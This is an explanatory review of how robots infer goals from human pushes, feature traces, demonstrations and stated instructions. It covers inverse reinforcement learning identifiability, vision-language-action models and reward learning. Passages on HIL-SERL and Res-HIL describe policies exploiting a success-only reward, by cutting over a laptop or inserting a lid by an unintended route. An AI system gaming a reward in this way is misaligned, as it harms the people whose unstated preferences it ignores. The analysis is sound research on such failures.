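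The timing of a push may also be informative. A person who stops the arm as soon as it turns towards the laptop has reacted to its direction, before the cup has reached anything. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied 3,585 corrections from 120 people who supervised an arm placing blocks in holes. They trained a neural network to predict when people would intervene, using features such as how directly the arm was heading for its goal. Given a correction, the software could then estimate which goal would make a push at that moment likely.

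For corrections in the first 90% of the arm's path, combining the timing with where the person grasped the gripper and which way they first moved it gave a better estimate of the intended hole than using the timing alone or the position and direction alone. When the researchers included later corrections, adding the timing made the estimate worse than using position and direction alone. The timing also didn't improve the estimate once the person had let go, because people usually released the gripper close to the hole.

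Timing can thus help a robot guess sooner where someone wants an object to go. The experiment doesn't show that timing helps with a preference such as how far to stay from a laptop. The analysis used recorded data, and no robot acted on these estimates. Timing is also a noisy signal, since Wang and colleagues had previously found that people intervened earlier, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent.

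### Teaching a feature that the robot lacks

A push can also be about a feature that the robot doesn't measure. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (FERL; Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) lets the person teach the missing feature. When none of the robot's existing features explains a push well, the robot asks for "feature traces". For example, to teach the robot about keeping away from a laptop, the person puts the gripper above the laptop, where the feature is strong, and leads it away until the distance feels comfortable. They repeat this in a few directions and from different heights.

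A neural network then learns a value between 0 and 1 for every position. It assumes that the value falls along each trace, allowing for some human error:

P(s has a higher value than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / [exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))].

Here s is an earlier point on the trace and s′ is a later one. Every pair of points is a training example, so a trace with 39 points, the average in one experiment, gives 741 examples. Training also pushes all the starting points towards the same value, and does the same for the end points. Once the network has learned the feature, the robot goes back to the original push and updates the new feature's weight.

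A trace conveys one feature at a time, whereas a demonstration has to convey both which features matter and how to trade them off. A trace also covers places that a good demonstration would avoid, such as directly above the keyboard. The extended version by Bobu (2022) applies the same division to learning before the task. People first teach the features separately, then the reward that combines them.

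Bobu and colleagues used an expert's traces on a real arm to recover the intended reward, and did so more accurately than a neural network that learned from full demonstrations. This was true in all three tasks and for every amount of data they tried. Because the pandemic ruled out a study in person, they then asked 12 people to teach three features by dragging a simulated arm with a cursor. The results were much closer to an expert's than to those from random features.

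These results are encouraging for so little teaching, but the researchers had told participants which feature to teach. Someone who has just pushed an arm away from a laptop would have to work out what the robot was missing. The network also had trouble learning from positions and rotations together, so the researchers gave it only whichever of the two mattered for each feature.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

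Traces can still be ambiguous. If a mug stands beside the laptop in every trace, leading the gripper away from one also leads it away from the other. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) propose in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that the person move the objects instead. Their method, FERRET, replays the same robot motion while the person rearranges the scene until the motion becomes acceptable. The path, its length and the robot's posture stay the same, so only the moved objects can explain the improvement.

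They tested a scene with a laptop and a harmless cup beside it. None of their models learned that only the laptop mattered when trained on traces that moved the robot. One model learned a feature close to the correct one when trained on traces that moved the laptop. This model describes every object by its position relative to the gripper, so moving the laptop left has the same effect on its input as moving the gripper right. Two models that had to learn the relations between objects marked too wide an area as dangerous, and FERL failed to connect the feature with the laptop.

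In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The training data included traces with a closed cup, labelled as showing no preference. The two models that learned the relations themselves had nearly zero error for the closed cup. FERL treated both cups alike because its input didn't indicate whether a cup was open.

The authors generated all the traces themselves and plan a user study but have not run one. The results therefore show that moving objects can supply information that moving the robot doesn't, but not that people would think of doing it or would do it clearly enough. Outside an experiment, someone may also move a laptop just to use it, without meaning to teach the robot anything.

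### Showing someone how, or just getting it done

The same doubt applies to demonstrations. Ho and colleagues distinguish "doing" a task from "showing" it, and predict that people who are showing will choose paths that would help an observer identify the goal:

P(path | reward, showing) ∝ P(reward | path)^k.

The probability on the right is what an observer would infer if they thought the person was only doing the task. The exponent k measures how strongly the teacher favours informative paths. A teacher who wants to show the robot that notebooks are harmless might guide the cup over one that isn't on the way.

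Ho and colleagues tested this with online games on a grid. In one game, some colours of tile were safe and others lost the player points. People who were just playing took efficient routes. People who knew that a partner would learn from their moves wandered over several safe colours and sometimes went round in loops. They returned to squares they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for people who were just playing. Loops take little effort in an online game, and people may make fewer of them when guiding a heavy robot arm that holds a full cup.

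A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm learned the rewards better from people showing the task than from people just doing it, even though it assumed that everyone was just doing it. But Ho and colleagues had prevented it from assigning a positive reward to any tile colour. Without that restriction, it might have treated looping over a colour as a sign that people liked being there.

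*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models teaching as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. Each sees what the other does. Because the robot's later actions also affect the person's reward, the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without anyone programming either behaviour.

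In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A staple is worth 0.51 to the person and a paperclip 0.49. If the person ignores the robot, they make two staples. The robot learns only that they prefer staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If they make one of each instead, they lose 0.02, but the robot infers that they value the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that expert behaviour isn't always the best way to teach, even when the robot expects an expert.

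Losey and colleagues call this game the most general description of physical interaction, but their robot uses a much simpler model. It learns from pushes when they come and never acts to find out more. The full game is hard to solve, though *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduced the computation required. In its solutions, the simulated person teaches and the robot interprets the person's actions as teaching.

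### When the person is not teaching

Such solutions depend on the teacher and the robot having compatible expectations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a real system would have to handle coordination failures. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) adds that people may find ordinary, near-optimal demonstrations easier to give, because teaching well requires thinking about how the robot learns as well as about the task.

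A robot that assumes people are teaching it will infer too much from what an ordinary person leaves out. Suppose a laptop stands near the direct path to the coaster. People who don't care about the laptop take the direct path 90% of the time, and people who do care still take it 70% of the time because they are in a hurry. If the robot considers both kinds of person equally likely and assumes they are just doing the task, then after seeing someone take the direct path it will be 56% sure that the person doesn't care, which is a reasonable conclusion from weak evidence.

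Suppose the robot assumes that the person is teaching, with k = 5 in Ho and colleagues' formula. A teacher who cared would almost certainly have deliberately gone around the laptop, so the same direct path makes the robot 94% sure that the person doesn't care. In this example, the robot would wrongly reach that conclusion for 70% of the people who do care, and might then carry coffee over their laptops.

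An accidental push can mislead the robot in a similar way, because the update rule treats every force as deliberate. Suppose the robot has learned a weight of −0.6 on closeness to the laptop, and someone stumbles against the arm, bending its path so that closeness rises by 0.6. With α = 1, the weight returns to zero, and the robot loses what it had learned about the laptop. Updating one feature at a time doesn't help, because closeness is the feature that changed most.

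*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) suggests checking whether a person could have produced the same change in the objective with less effort. If so, they probably meant something else, or nothing at all. This check could catch a hard, clumsy shove, but a light knock in a plausible direction would still look like a correction.

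## The view that goals should be stated separately from demonstrations

A robot that infers what people want from their pushes can mistake an accidental push for a request. Telling it the goal avoids this mistake. Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine, who worked on inferring rewards in *Guided Cost Learning*, have since helped build several systems that take this approach. Demonstrations teach these robots how to grasp, carry and release things. The goal comes from a sentence, such as "put the coffee on the coaster", or from a test that checks whether the cup is on the coaster.

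The argument for stating goals separately is that verbal instructions and demonstrations leave out different information. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) point out in *π0.7* that "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the arm should grasp the handle. A demonstration shows the grasp, but not whether the teacher wanted the door open or wanted the milk. If the goal is stated separately, the robot also doesn't need to compute the difficult sum over every path the teacher could have taken.

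### Copying the teacher in chunks

These systems usually learn movement by behaviour cloning, that is, by copying the demonstrator's actions. The software adjusts a neural network to maximise

Σ log π(aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊ₕ | oₜ, c).

Here oₜ is what the robot senses at time t, c is the instruction, if there is one, and π is the probability the network gives to the actions the teacher took over the next few moments. The sum covers every moment of every demonstration. It measures only how closely the network matches the teacher's actions, and has no term for whether the cup reached the coaster.

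An action chunk is a run of actions that the policy predicts together. Chunks help limit the build-up of small errors. When the arm drifts by a centimetre, the scene looks slightly unlike any demonstration, so the policy predicts a slightly worse action and the arm drifts further. In a 17-second task with 30 commands a second, predicting 100 commands at a time instead of one cuts the number of predictions from about 510 to five or six, which leaves fewer chances for this drift to grow.

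Chunks also suit large models. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that these models may compute only a few times a second, while the robot needs tens of commands each second. But the arm doesn't respond to new images while it works through a chunk. If someone slid the laptop into the cup's path, a robot with 100-command chunks could take more than three seconds to react.

Averaging is another problem. If the teacher passes 30 centimetres to the left of the laptop in half the demonstrations and 30 centimetres to the right in the other half, a network that minimises squared error would output the average offset, zero, and the arm would carry the coffee over the keyboard.

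A diffusion policy avoids this by learning to turn random numbers into actions. During training, the software adds noise to the teacher's actions and the network learns to remove it. To choose an action, the robot starts with random numbers and refines them into an action over several steps. Some starting values lead to the left-hand detour and others to the right-hand one, but hardly any lead to the middle.

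Many newer models use a close relative, flow matching, which mixes noise and action in changing proportions:

x_s = (1 − s) × noise + s × action.

As s goes from 0 to 1, the mixture changes from noise into the teacher's action. The network learns to predict the direction, action − noise, from the mixture, s, the robot's observations and any instruction. If the noise is 5 and the action is 30, the direction is 25, and ten steps of 2.5 go from 5 to 30.

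### What a vision-language-action model takes in

A vision-language-action model adds words to this scheme. Developers start with a network trained on web images and text, so it already connects the word "coaster" with what coasters look like. They then train it further on data from many robots. The policy takes in camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction, and outputs a chunk of motor commands.

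The model that Ai and colleagues built at the company Physical Intelligence has about five billion parameters. Four billion are in the vision-language network, and 860 million are in an "action expert" that uses flow matching to produce 50 commands at a time. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before it uses the next prediction. The model also accepts pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later, and a separate image generator can supply them.

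Its training data include clumsy and failed attempts, each labeled for speed, quality (1 to 5), and mistakes. When the robot works, the prompt specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. Without these labels, the model did worse on every task in that comparison.

A person can also talk the robot through an unfamiliar task. Ai and colleagues did this to get a sweet potato into an air fryer, giving one short instruction after another. The person decides the order of the steps, and the robot uses movements it learned from earlier demonstrations. The researchers can then use these instructions to train a second policy that issues them itself.

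Most robot demonstrations for such models come from teleoperation. Behaviour cloning needs pairs of images and commands, and a teleoperated robot produces both while the operator stays out of view. Hand guidance requires the replays and image repairs described earlier to produce such pairs.

Developers adapt a model to a particular robot or task by fine-tuning it on a smaller set of demonstrations. They can update all of the model's weights, only the action expert, or a small set of added weights called low-rank adapters. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) introduced a service that lets customers fine-tune Physical Intelligence's latest models on data from their own robots.

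### Four policies and 12 to 200 demonstrations

How many demonstrations does a new task need? Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, compared four policies on a low-cost arm that had to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. Two of them, ACT (a transformer that predicts action chunks) and Diffusion Policy, learned the task from scratch. The other two, SmolVLA and Physical Intelligence's π0.5, are pretrained vision-language-action models. One operator recorded all the demonstrations by teleoperation. Cowling scored 1,340 attempts in all, and the main success rates were as follows:

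| Policy | 12 demonstrations | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 3% | 28% | 45% | 93% | 88% |
| π0.5, whole action expert fine-tuned | 40% | 70% | 68% | 75% | 73% |
| SmolVLA | 5% | 10% | 53% | 35% | 38% |
| Diffusion Policy, idle start removed | 0% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 40% |

With 12 or 25 demonstrations, π0.5 was far ahead. SmolVLA, whose pretraining used much less robot data, had no such lead, so pretraining alone doesn't guarantee one. At 100 and 200 demonstrations, π0.5 had no measurable advantage over ACT. ACT's lead could be due to chance, since each figure in the top two rows is based on 40 attempts. When Cowling tested the same trained model twice on the same ten ball placements, the results differed by two successes on average.

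The results also depend on choices other than the number of demonstrations. When Cowling fine-tuned π0.5 with low-rank adapters instead of training the whole action expert, the model succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts. Every training run had a fixed length, so the models with 200 demonstrations trained on each frame far less often, which may explain why some curves level off or fall. The tests covered only one task on one arm, in dimmer light than the demonstrations.

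In the first trials of Diffusion Policy, the arm never started moving in 106 of 110 attempts. The demonstrations began with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds, before the operator moved, and the policy had most likely learned to stay still at the starting position. After Cowling cut the pause and retrained the policy, the failure fell to 15 of 150 attempts. SmolVLA was given an instruction, but its arm still never started in 94 of 200 attempts. Behaviour cloning copies the operator's hesitation along with their skill, even when the goal is stated.

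ACT and Diffusion Policy received no language instruction, yet ACT learned to choose the green ball. Every demonstration had the same goal, so the policy did not need words to specify it.

### Instructions that the model ignores

That can become a problem if a model learns to do without the words entirely. *LangForce* (2026) trained a vision-language-action model with the instructions hidden and tested it on 24 simulated tasks. It succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a model that received instructions. The scenes and tasks closely resembled those in training, so the model could usually infer the task from the images.

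If every demonstration with a cup on the desk ends at the coaster, a robot trained on them may head for the coaster even when someone asks it to put the cup on the shelf. Ai and colleagues tested this by asking a robot to put dishes in the trash and trash in the dish bin, the reverse of its training demonstrations. Their model did much better than its predecessors, which suggests that varied data and detailed prompts help. But stating the goal separately is useful only if the correct action in the training data depended on the stated goal.

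### Results in unfamiliar homes

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) described generalisation to new settings and objects as the biggest challenge in robotics. In their February 2026 review of the field, *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain found that pretrained models had become the default for difficult manipulation, but that developers rarely showed them working in new places. Laundry and tidying were the exceptions among household tasks.

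Ai and colleagues then tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from its training data. The robot had to follow sequences of three to six instructions, such as tidying items and wiping up spills, and π0.7 clearly outperformed the company's earlier models. In a test of transferring a skill between machines, a robot with no laundry data of its own folded a T-shirt as well as expert operators did on their first try at teleoperating it.

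The humanoid-robot company Figure reported a larger home test in September 2026. Its Helix 2.5 model tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. It completed 56% of trials, while a model without pretraining on Figure's recordings of human behaviour completed 9%, according to Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026). The evaluation was blind, with 237 successes in 420 trials, according to the Chinese technology report *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (爱范儿, 2026).

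The robot had learned all three tasks elsewhere, so Figure's term "zero-shot" means only that the homes and objects were new, as the Chinese outlet Tencent Technology explains in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole job without a person intervening for safety. The weaker model started from random weights, so the comparison shows that pretraining on human behaviour helps a great deal, but not that it beats pretraining on web images or robot data.

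### Practising until a test says yes

Some researchers use imitation only to get the robot started. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called HIL-SERL that begins with 20 to 30 demonstrations and then practises on the real robot. A success classifier, a network trained to recognise the finished task, gives a reward of 1 on completion and 0 otherwise. When the robot goes wrong, a person can take over with a 3D mouse. PAKT trained its hand-guided policies in much the same way.

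The robot learns a value Q(s, a), its estimate of the future reward after taking action a in situation s. Training moves this estimate towards

r + γQ(s′, a′),

where r is the reward it receives at once, s′ and a′ are the next situation and action, and γ is slightly below 1. A success that is n steps away is therefore worth γⁿ. Each batch of training data comes half from the demonstrations and half from the robot's own practice, including the person's corrections.

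The system learned to assemble a timing belt, fit parts to a computer motherboard and whip a block out of a Jenga tower, generally within one to two and a half hours of training per task. On average it succeeded about twice as often as imitation learning with the same amount of human data, and worked 1.8 times as fast. It was faster partly because γ makes earlier successes worth more.

In the coffee task, that preference for speed puts the laptop at risk. Suppose the direct path over the keyboard takes 50 steps and the detour takes 70. The classifier gives the same reward for both, because the cup ends up on the coaster either way. With γ at 0.99, that reward is worth 0.61 on the direct path and 0.49 on the detour, so practice would push the robot towards the keyboard. The demonstrations don't prevent this, because HIL-SERL uses them as examples of what leads to success and has no penalty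 for departing from them.

Something similar happened on a real robot in *Res-HIL* (2026), a later comparison. HIL-SERL followed the prescribed sequence for inserting a vent lid in 84% of trials. In the rest it pushed the lid through the opening some other way, and counting those trials as successes would have raised its score to 100%. HIL-SERL also failed both cable tasks, so the near-perfect results of Luo and colleagues don't extend to every task.

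An engineer could add a penalty whenever a camera detects the cup above the laptop, but someone would have to think of the laptop in advance, as with any written reward. The person supervising the practice could also steer the arm around the laptop. That would give the robot examples of successful detours, but carrying the cup over the keyboard would still earn the full reward.

Large models now learn from their own practice too. Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning to train separate versions of an earlier model, π*0.6, for making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. Ai and colleagues then added recordings of that practice to the training data for π0.7. This single model matched the specialized versions and was faster at laundry and boxes. *VLRLA* (2026) proposes improving a model during deployment without changing its weights, by giving it a history of its actions and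 rewards.

The quality labels in π0.7 could in principle convey more than a success test. Someone who sees a cup of coffee pass over a keyboard in a recording can mark a mistake even though the cup reached its destination. But this works only if the labeller shares the teacher's concern.

### A general reasoning model at the controls

A model trained on a wide range of text may have learned, without a label or a demonstration, that coffee damages laptops. In *Learning from Physical Experience*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) connected GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to a two-armed robot without changing the model's weights. At each step, the model receives the task in words, camera images and the robot's state, and outputs one motion command and a note stating the intent.

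On its own, the model completed 2 of 36 trials across 12 tasks. With a memory of its earlier observations, actions and results, it completed 19. Zeng and colleagues then added LEXP, a system in which a planner splits the task into steps. A second module records lessons from the robot's attempts and when each one applies, then turns the relevant lessons into advice before the next action. With LEXP, the robot completed 23 trials.

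In one task, the robot had to move bread with tongs but couldn't see their tips. It took 333 seconds to begin an action that gave it a better view. On the next two attempts, with the lesson stored, it took 88 and 83 seconds to start looking with the camera on its free arm.

The benefit of memory is clear, but the difference between 19 and 23 successes could easily be chance. On three of the tasks, the full system succeeded in 7 of 9 trials, compared with 3 of 9 without stored lessons, but this sample is also small. No version of the system succeeded at folding a towel or sweeping.

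LEXP strengthens the case for stating goals in words, because the model had no demonstrations of most of these tasks to copy. The model also responded to spoken-style corrections during a task, producing a 12.8-centimetre lift when asked for more clearance. Some of its skill came from general reasoning and trial and error instead of a teacher, which challenges part of the original argument. Zeng and colleagues scored physical completion of the task, which doesn't measure whether such a model would keep coffee away from a laptop without being told.

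### The missing sense of touch

Rodney Brooks, who founded the robot maker Rethink Robotics, doubts that demonstrations of this kind can convey skill. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argued that learning from huge datasets worked for speech, images and text because engineers already knew how to capture the right signals. Nobody has a comparable way to record and replay touch. A human fingertip has about 1,000 pressure receptors, while most robot data consist of images and joint positions.

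Brooks illustrates the point with an experiment in which a person takes a match from a box and lights it. The task takes seven seconds normally and about four times as long with numb fingertips. He concludes that training humanoid robots on video alone will not make them dexterous, and calls the idea that they will match human manual work within decades "pure fantasy thinking".

Figure's home results don't refute Brooks. He quotes a colleague, Benjie Holson, who had already explained that towels are easy because a robot can fold them with a simple pinch, little force and a precision of one to three centimetres. Figure has also added touch; *Introducing Helix 02* lists fingertip touch sensors and palm cameras among the model's inputs. The five-fingered hand that Zhang and colleagues tested failed most of its trials without force control.

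Other results suggest that robots can do more without touch than Brooks allows. With memory, GPT-6 Astra picked up cable ties and keys in all six trials and a hex key in two of three, using only cameras and the robot's state. On Cowling's arm, which also had no touch sensors, π0.5 usually reached the ball but often lost it. ACT almost stopped losing the ball on the same hardware when it had 100 or more demonstrations, which suggests that the lack of touch doesn't fully explain π0.5's failures.

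*Pixel-UMI* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) combined recorded demonstrations with later corrections. People first recorded tasks with wearable grippers that captured motion and images but no forces. The resulting policies struggled with contact, as Brooks would expect. The robot then tried the tasks while people corrected it. After two rounds, average progress on two contact-heavy tasks had risen by 73 percentage points. The corrections supplied commands that work under contact, without a recording of the forces on the human hand.

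Brooks is therefore right that images and motion leave out something important, but the person with numb fingertips in his own example still lit the match. Lacking touch may mostly make robots slower and less reliable, rather than unable to do tasks, at least with grippers that only open and close. The evidence on hands with many fingers fits his view better.

### The data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, accepts that data will eventually produce general-purpose robots but questions how soon. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), he estimates that a person would need 100,000 years to take in the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of teleoperated robot data at the time contained about one year of data. Many people and robots working in parallel had collected it in less than a year. At that rate, robots would need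 100,000 years to catch up.

Goldberg doesn't expect simulation or internet video to supply the missing data. Simulators get friction and contact slightly wrong, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Video doesn't show exact finger positions in three dimensions. He recommends using conventional engineering where learning falls short, so that robots can start working and collect data as they go. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years from robots sorting packages.

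Figure is trying to close the gap by recording people instead of robots, and its *Introducing Index* describes an app through which the public supplies data. The company says it collects about 35 minutes of new human experience every second, 腾讯科技 reports. At that rate, it would collect 100,000 years' worth in about 48 years. These recordings lack the robot commands that Goldberg considers necessary, but the rise from 9% to 56% shows that a robot can benefit from them.

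The comparison with language models may also overstate how much data each new task requires. With pretraining, π0.5 reached 70% in Cowling's test from 25 demonstrations, about seven minutes of recording. The pretraining used far more data, but one company can do it once for many customers.

Goldberg's estimate assumed 2025 rates of data collection, and collection has already become much faster. His point about reliability has held up better. His plan needs robots useful enough to keep working while they collect data. Rivière and Denain put the reliability of the best warehouse robots above 99%, based on interviews with roboticists, but a household robot that finishes 56% of its chores still needs someone at home to do the rest.

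## Whether demonstrations can pin down a goal

Larger datasets should make robots more skilful, but a robot may still not learn what a particular teacher wants. The teacher's behaviour may fit several goals equally well, however often the teacher repeats it. The teacher may also make mistakes that look like preferences, or care about something the robot doesn't measure. These problems need different remedies, and more demonstrations help with only some of them.

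### Several rewards for one behaviour

Ng and Russell used "degeneracy" in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* to mean that a large set of rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is in this set because every path then earns the same amount, so none beats the teacher's.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's exact condition. A behaviour π is optimal for a reward R if and only if, for every action a,

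(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R lists the reward for each state. P_π holds the probabilities of moving between states under the observed behaviour, and P_a holds the probabilities if the person takes action a instead. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total future reward from each state, so the inequality means that no departure from the observed behaviour leads to better states on average. If R is zero, the left side is zero and the condition holds for any behaviour.

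Part of this ambiguity is harmless, because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, never changes which behaviour is best. Amin and Singh treat the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) as the same reward in different units.

The maximum-entropy model also weakens the case for the zero reward, because a person with no preferences would choose among paths at random. In the earlier coffee example, such a person would take the moderate detour a third of the time, while a person with moderate concern for the laptop would take it 73% of the time. After repeated demonstrations of the detour, a robot could soon tell the two apart.

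Other rewards tie exactly. Suppose one candidate reward penalises closeness to the laptop, and another penalises closeness to the spot on the desk where the laptop stood during every demonstration. Both use a weight of 2 and the path lengths from before. Then someone moves the laptop to the side, into the space that the moderate detour used to cross:

| Path | Both rewards, original scene | Avoid the laptop, new scene | Avoid the old spot, new scene |
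|---|---|---|---|
| A, straight | −3.0 | −1.6 | −3.0 |
| B, moderate detour | −1.8 | −3.4 | −1.8 |
| C, wide detour | −2.0 | −2.4 | −2.0 |

In the original scene both rewards favour B. In the new scene the robot that avoids the laptop goes straight, and the robot that avoids the old spot carries the coffee over the keyboard. A thousand demonstrations in the original scene would not change how likely one reward is relative to the other.

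Reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards along the way, produces ties of another kind. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, that an engineer can add

γΥ(s′) − Υ(s)

to the reward for every move from state s to state s′ without changing the best behaviour. Υ can assign any number to each state. Suppose it is 10 when the cup is at the midpoint of its route and 0 everywhere else. With γ at 0.99, the robot gains 9.9 when it reaches the midpoint and loses 10 when it leaves one step later. Discounting shrinks that loss to 9.9, so the two cancel.

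They cancel in any scene, as long as the robot calculates the extra reward from where the cup goes. But a robot might instead learn a reward for its own commands. If the command "forward" always brought the cup to the midpoint during the demonstrations, a bonus of 9.9 for that command fits the demonstrations just as well. If a box then blocks the arm, the robot still receives 9.9 each time it tries to move forward, even though the arm stays where it is, so the best plan under this reward is to press against the box forever.

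Cao and colleagues calculate how much of the reward a person's behaviour leaves undetermined. With n states and k actions, specifying a reward for each pair of state and action takes n × k numbers. The probabilities of the person's choices fix only n × (k − 1) of them, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. With 100 states and six actions, 100 of the 600 numbers remain free, even if an observer knows those probabilities perfectly.

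### Demonstrations in changed scenes

Seeing the same person act in different environments narrows the set of possible rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant, provided the person chooses noisily in the way their model assumes. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that two environments are too similar to determine the reward if one shaping term in the first and another in the second turn the true reward into the same false one. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for recovering the reward from two experts.

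Amin and Singh let the learner choose the environments. Each observation rules out the rewards that violate its inequalities. If the learner can change the effects of actions at will, a small, logarithmic number of environments is enough. If it must choose from a fixed list, picking the most informative environment each time works nearly as well as the best strategy.

In the coffee task, moving the laptop between demonstrations helps identify the goal, especially if the candidate rewards predict different paths for the new position. In the new scene above, with β = 5, a teacher who avoids the laptop would go straight 98% of the time, while a teacher who avoids the laptop's old spot would do so 0.2% of the time. One straight demonstration therefore favours the laptop explanation by about 540 to 1.

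The theorems mostly assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every state of each environment, which is much more than a teacher will provide. A guided motion covers only a single path. Amin, Jiang and Singh study a more natural arrangement, in which the robot performs a series of tasks and receives a new demonstration whenever it surprises the person by doing worse than they would have done. The aim is to keep the number of surprises low, though even one could damage a laptop if the robot is moving a full cup near it.

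### Goals and mistakes

Changing the scene doesn't help if the teacher makes the same mistake in every scene. Suppose a teacher wants to keep the cup 30 centimetres from the laptop but always leaves 15 because the gap looks wider from where they stand. The robot will infer that 15 is enough. The maximum-entropy model allows for random errors, but repeating a consistent error strengthens the wrong conclusion. In the earlier example, the robot became confident from repeated moderate detours that the teacher was moderately concerned. It would make the same inference, with the same confidence, if a very worried teacher took those detours because they misjudged distance.

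Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observation can fix this. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p. The planner turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. The robot sees only the result,

p(R) = π.

Any reward can fit the teacher's behaviour if the planner, the process that turns a reward into actions, is chosen to match. The teacher may want a gap of exactly 15 centimetres and act perfectly to get it, may want nothing and simply move this way, or may want any path but this one and reliably do the opposite of what they want. Each explanation can predict everything the teacher will do in every scene, so no further demonstration could rule one out.

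Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The absurd explanations are very simple by this measure, because each needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code. A sensible explanation also has to specify how far the teacher misjudges distances and under what conditions. Reversing both the reward and the planner in any sensible explanation gives another explanation that is almost exactly as short.

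Failing to pin down the goal could in principle have severe consequences. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the robot does, some reward function compatible with the demonstrated behaviour gives it at least half of the greatest possible regret.

They prove the results about absurd and mirror-image explanations, assuming a "reasonable" programming language. They only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, and they support this with examples. One is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for something. A full account would have to include why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Such examples make the conjecture plausible, though more so for human values in general than for someone steering a cup around a laptop.

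Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that a few minimal assumptions about people will be enough to infer the rest. People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone.

A robot arm needs assumptions about its teacher to infer a goal, but for a task like keeping a cup away from a laptop, they look modest and are not hard to defend. Assuming that teachers generally act in favour of their goals rules out a teacher who does the opposite of what they want, and assuming that they care about something rules out one who wants nothing. It is harder to tell a perfect teacher from one who misjudges distance, but researchers could ask people to keep the cup 30 centimetres from the laptop and measure how far off they are. This would still assume that the participants were trying to follow the instruction,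 which seems safe. The danger is that nobody checks a false assumption, which can leave the robot confident in the wrong goal.

### When the robot lacks the right feature

If the robot can't measure something the teacher cares about, no set of weights describes the teacher correctly. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues proposed in 2020 that a robot can detect this problem from how badly its best explanation fits. The robot estimates the weights together with β, the measure of how rationally the person is acting. If β is very low even with the best weights, the person looks almost random under every goal the robot can represent.

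Suppose the robot measures only path length, and the teacher demonstrates B, the moderate detour. A is best if shorter paths are preferred and C is best if longer ones are, so no weight on length makes B the best choice. The best fit has a β of about 0.4 and gives B a probability of 0.34, hardly better than picking one of the three paths at random. If the robot also measured closeness to the laptop, a high β would fit well. A robot that detects a poor fit can learn less from the demonstration or, as in Bobu and colleagues' later method, ask the person to teach it the missing feature.

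This test has two weaknesses. A low β can also mean that the teacher was clumsy, so the robot still has to separate goals from mistakes. A good fit can also be misleading. If a person sits beside the laptop in every demonstration, a robot that measures only the distance to the person can fit the detour perfectly, so it does not ask. Moving either the person or the laptop, as a teacher using FERRET would, shows which one the detour is meant to avoid.

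### Asking whether a feature was neglected

A robot can also measure the right feature and misjudge its importance. If the cup's distance from the laptop varies widely between demonstrations, the teacher may not care about it, or may have been concentrating on keeping the cup level. Merker and colleagues model this by giving each feature its own β:

P(path | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(path)).

Here φᵢ is the feature, θᵢ is how much the teacher cares about it, and βᵢ is how consistently they attended to it. The demonstrations depend only on the product θᵢβᵢ, so strong concern with little attention (θᵢ = 2, βᵢ = 0.5) produces the same behaviour as weak concern with close attention (θᵢ = 0.5, βᵢ = 2). This is a small-scale version of the goals-and-mistakes problem.

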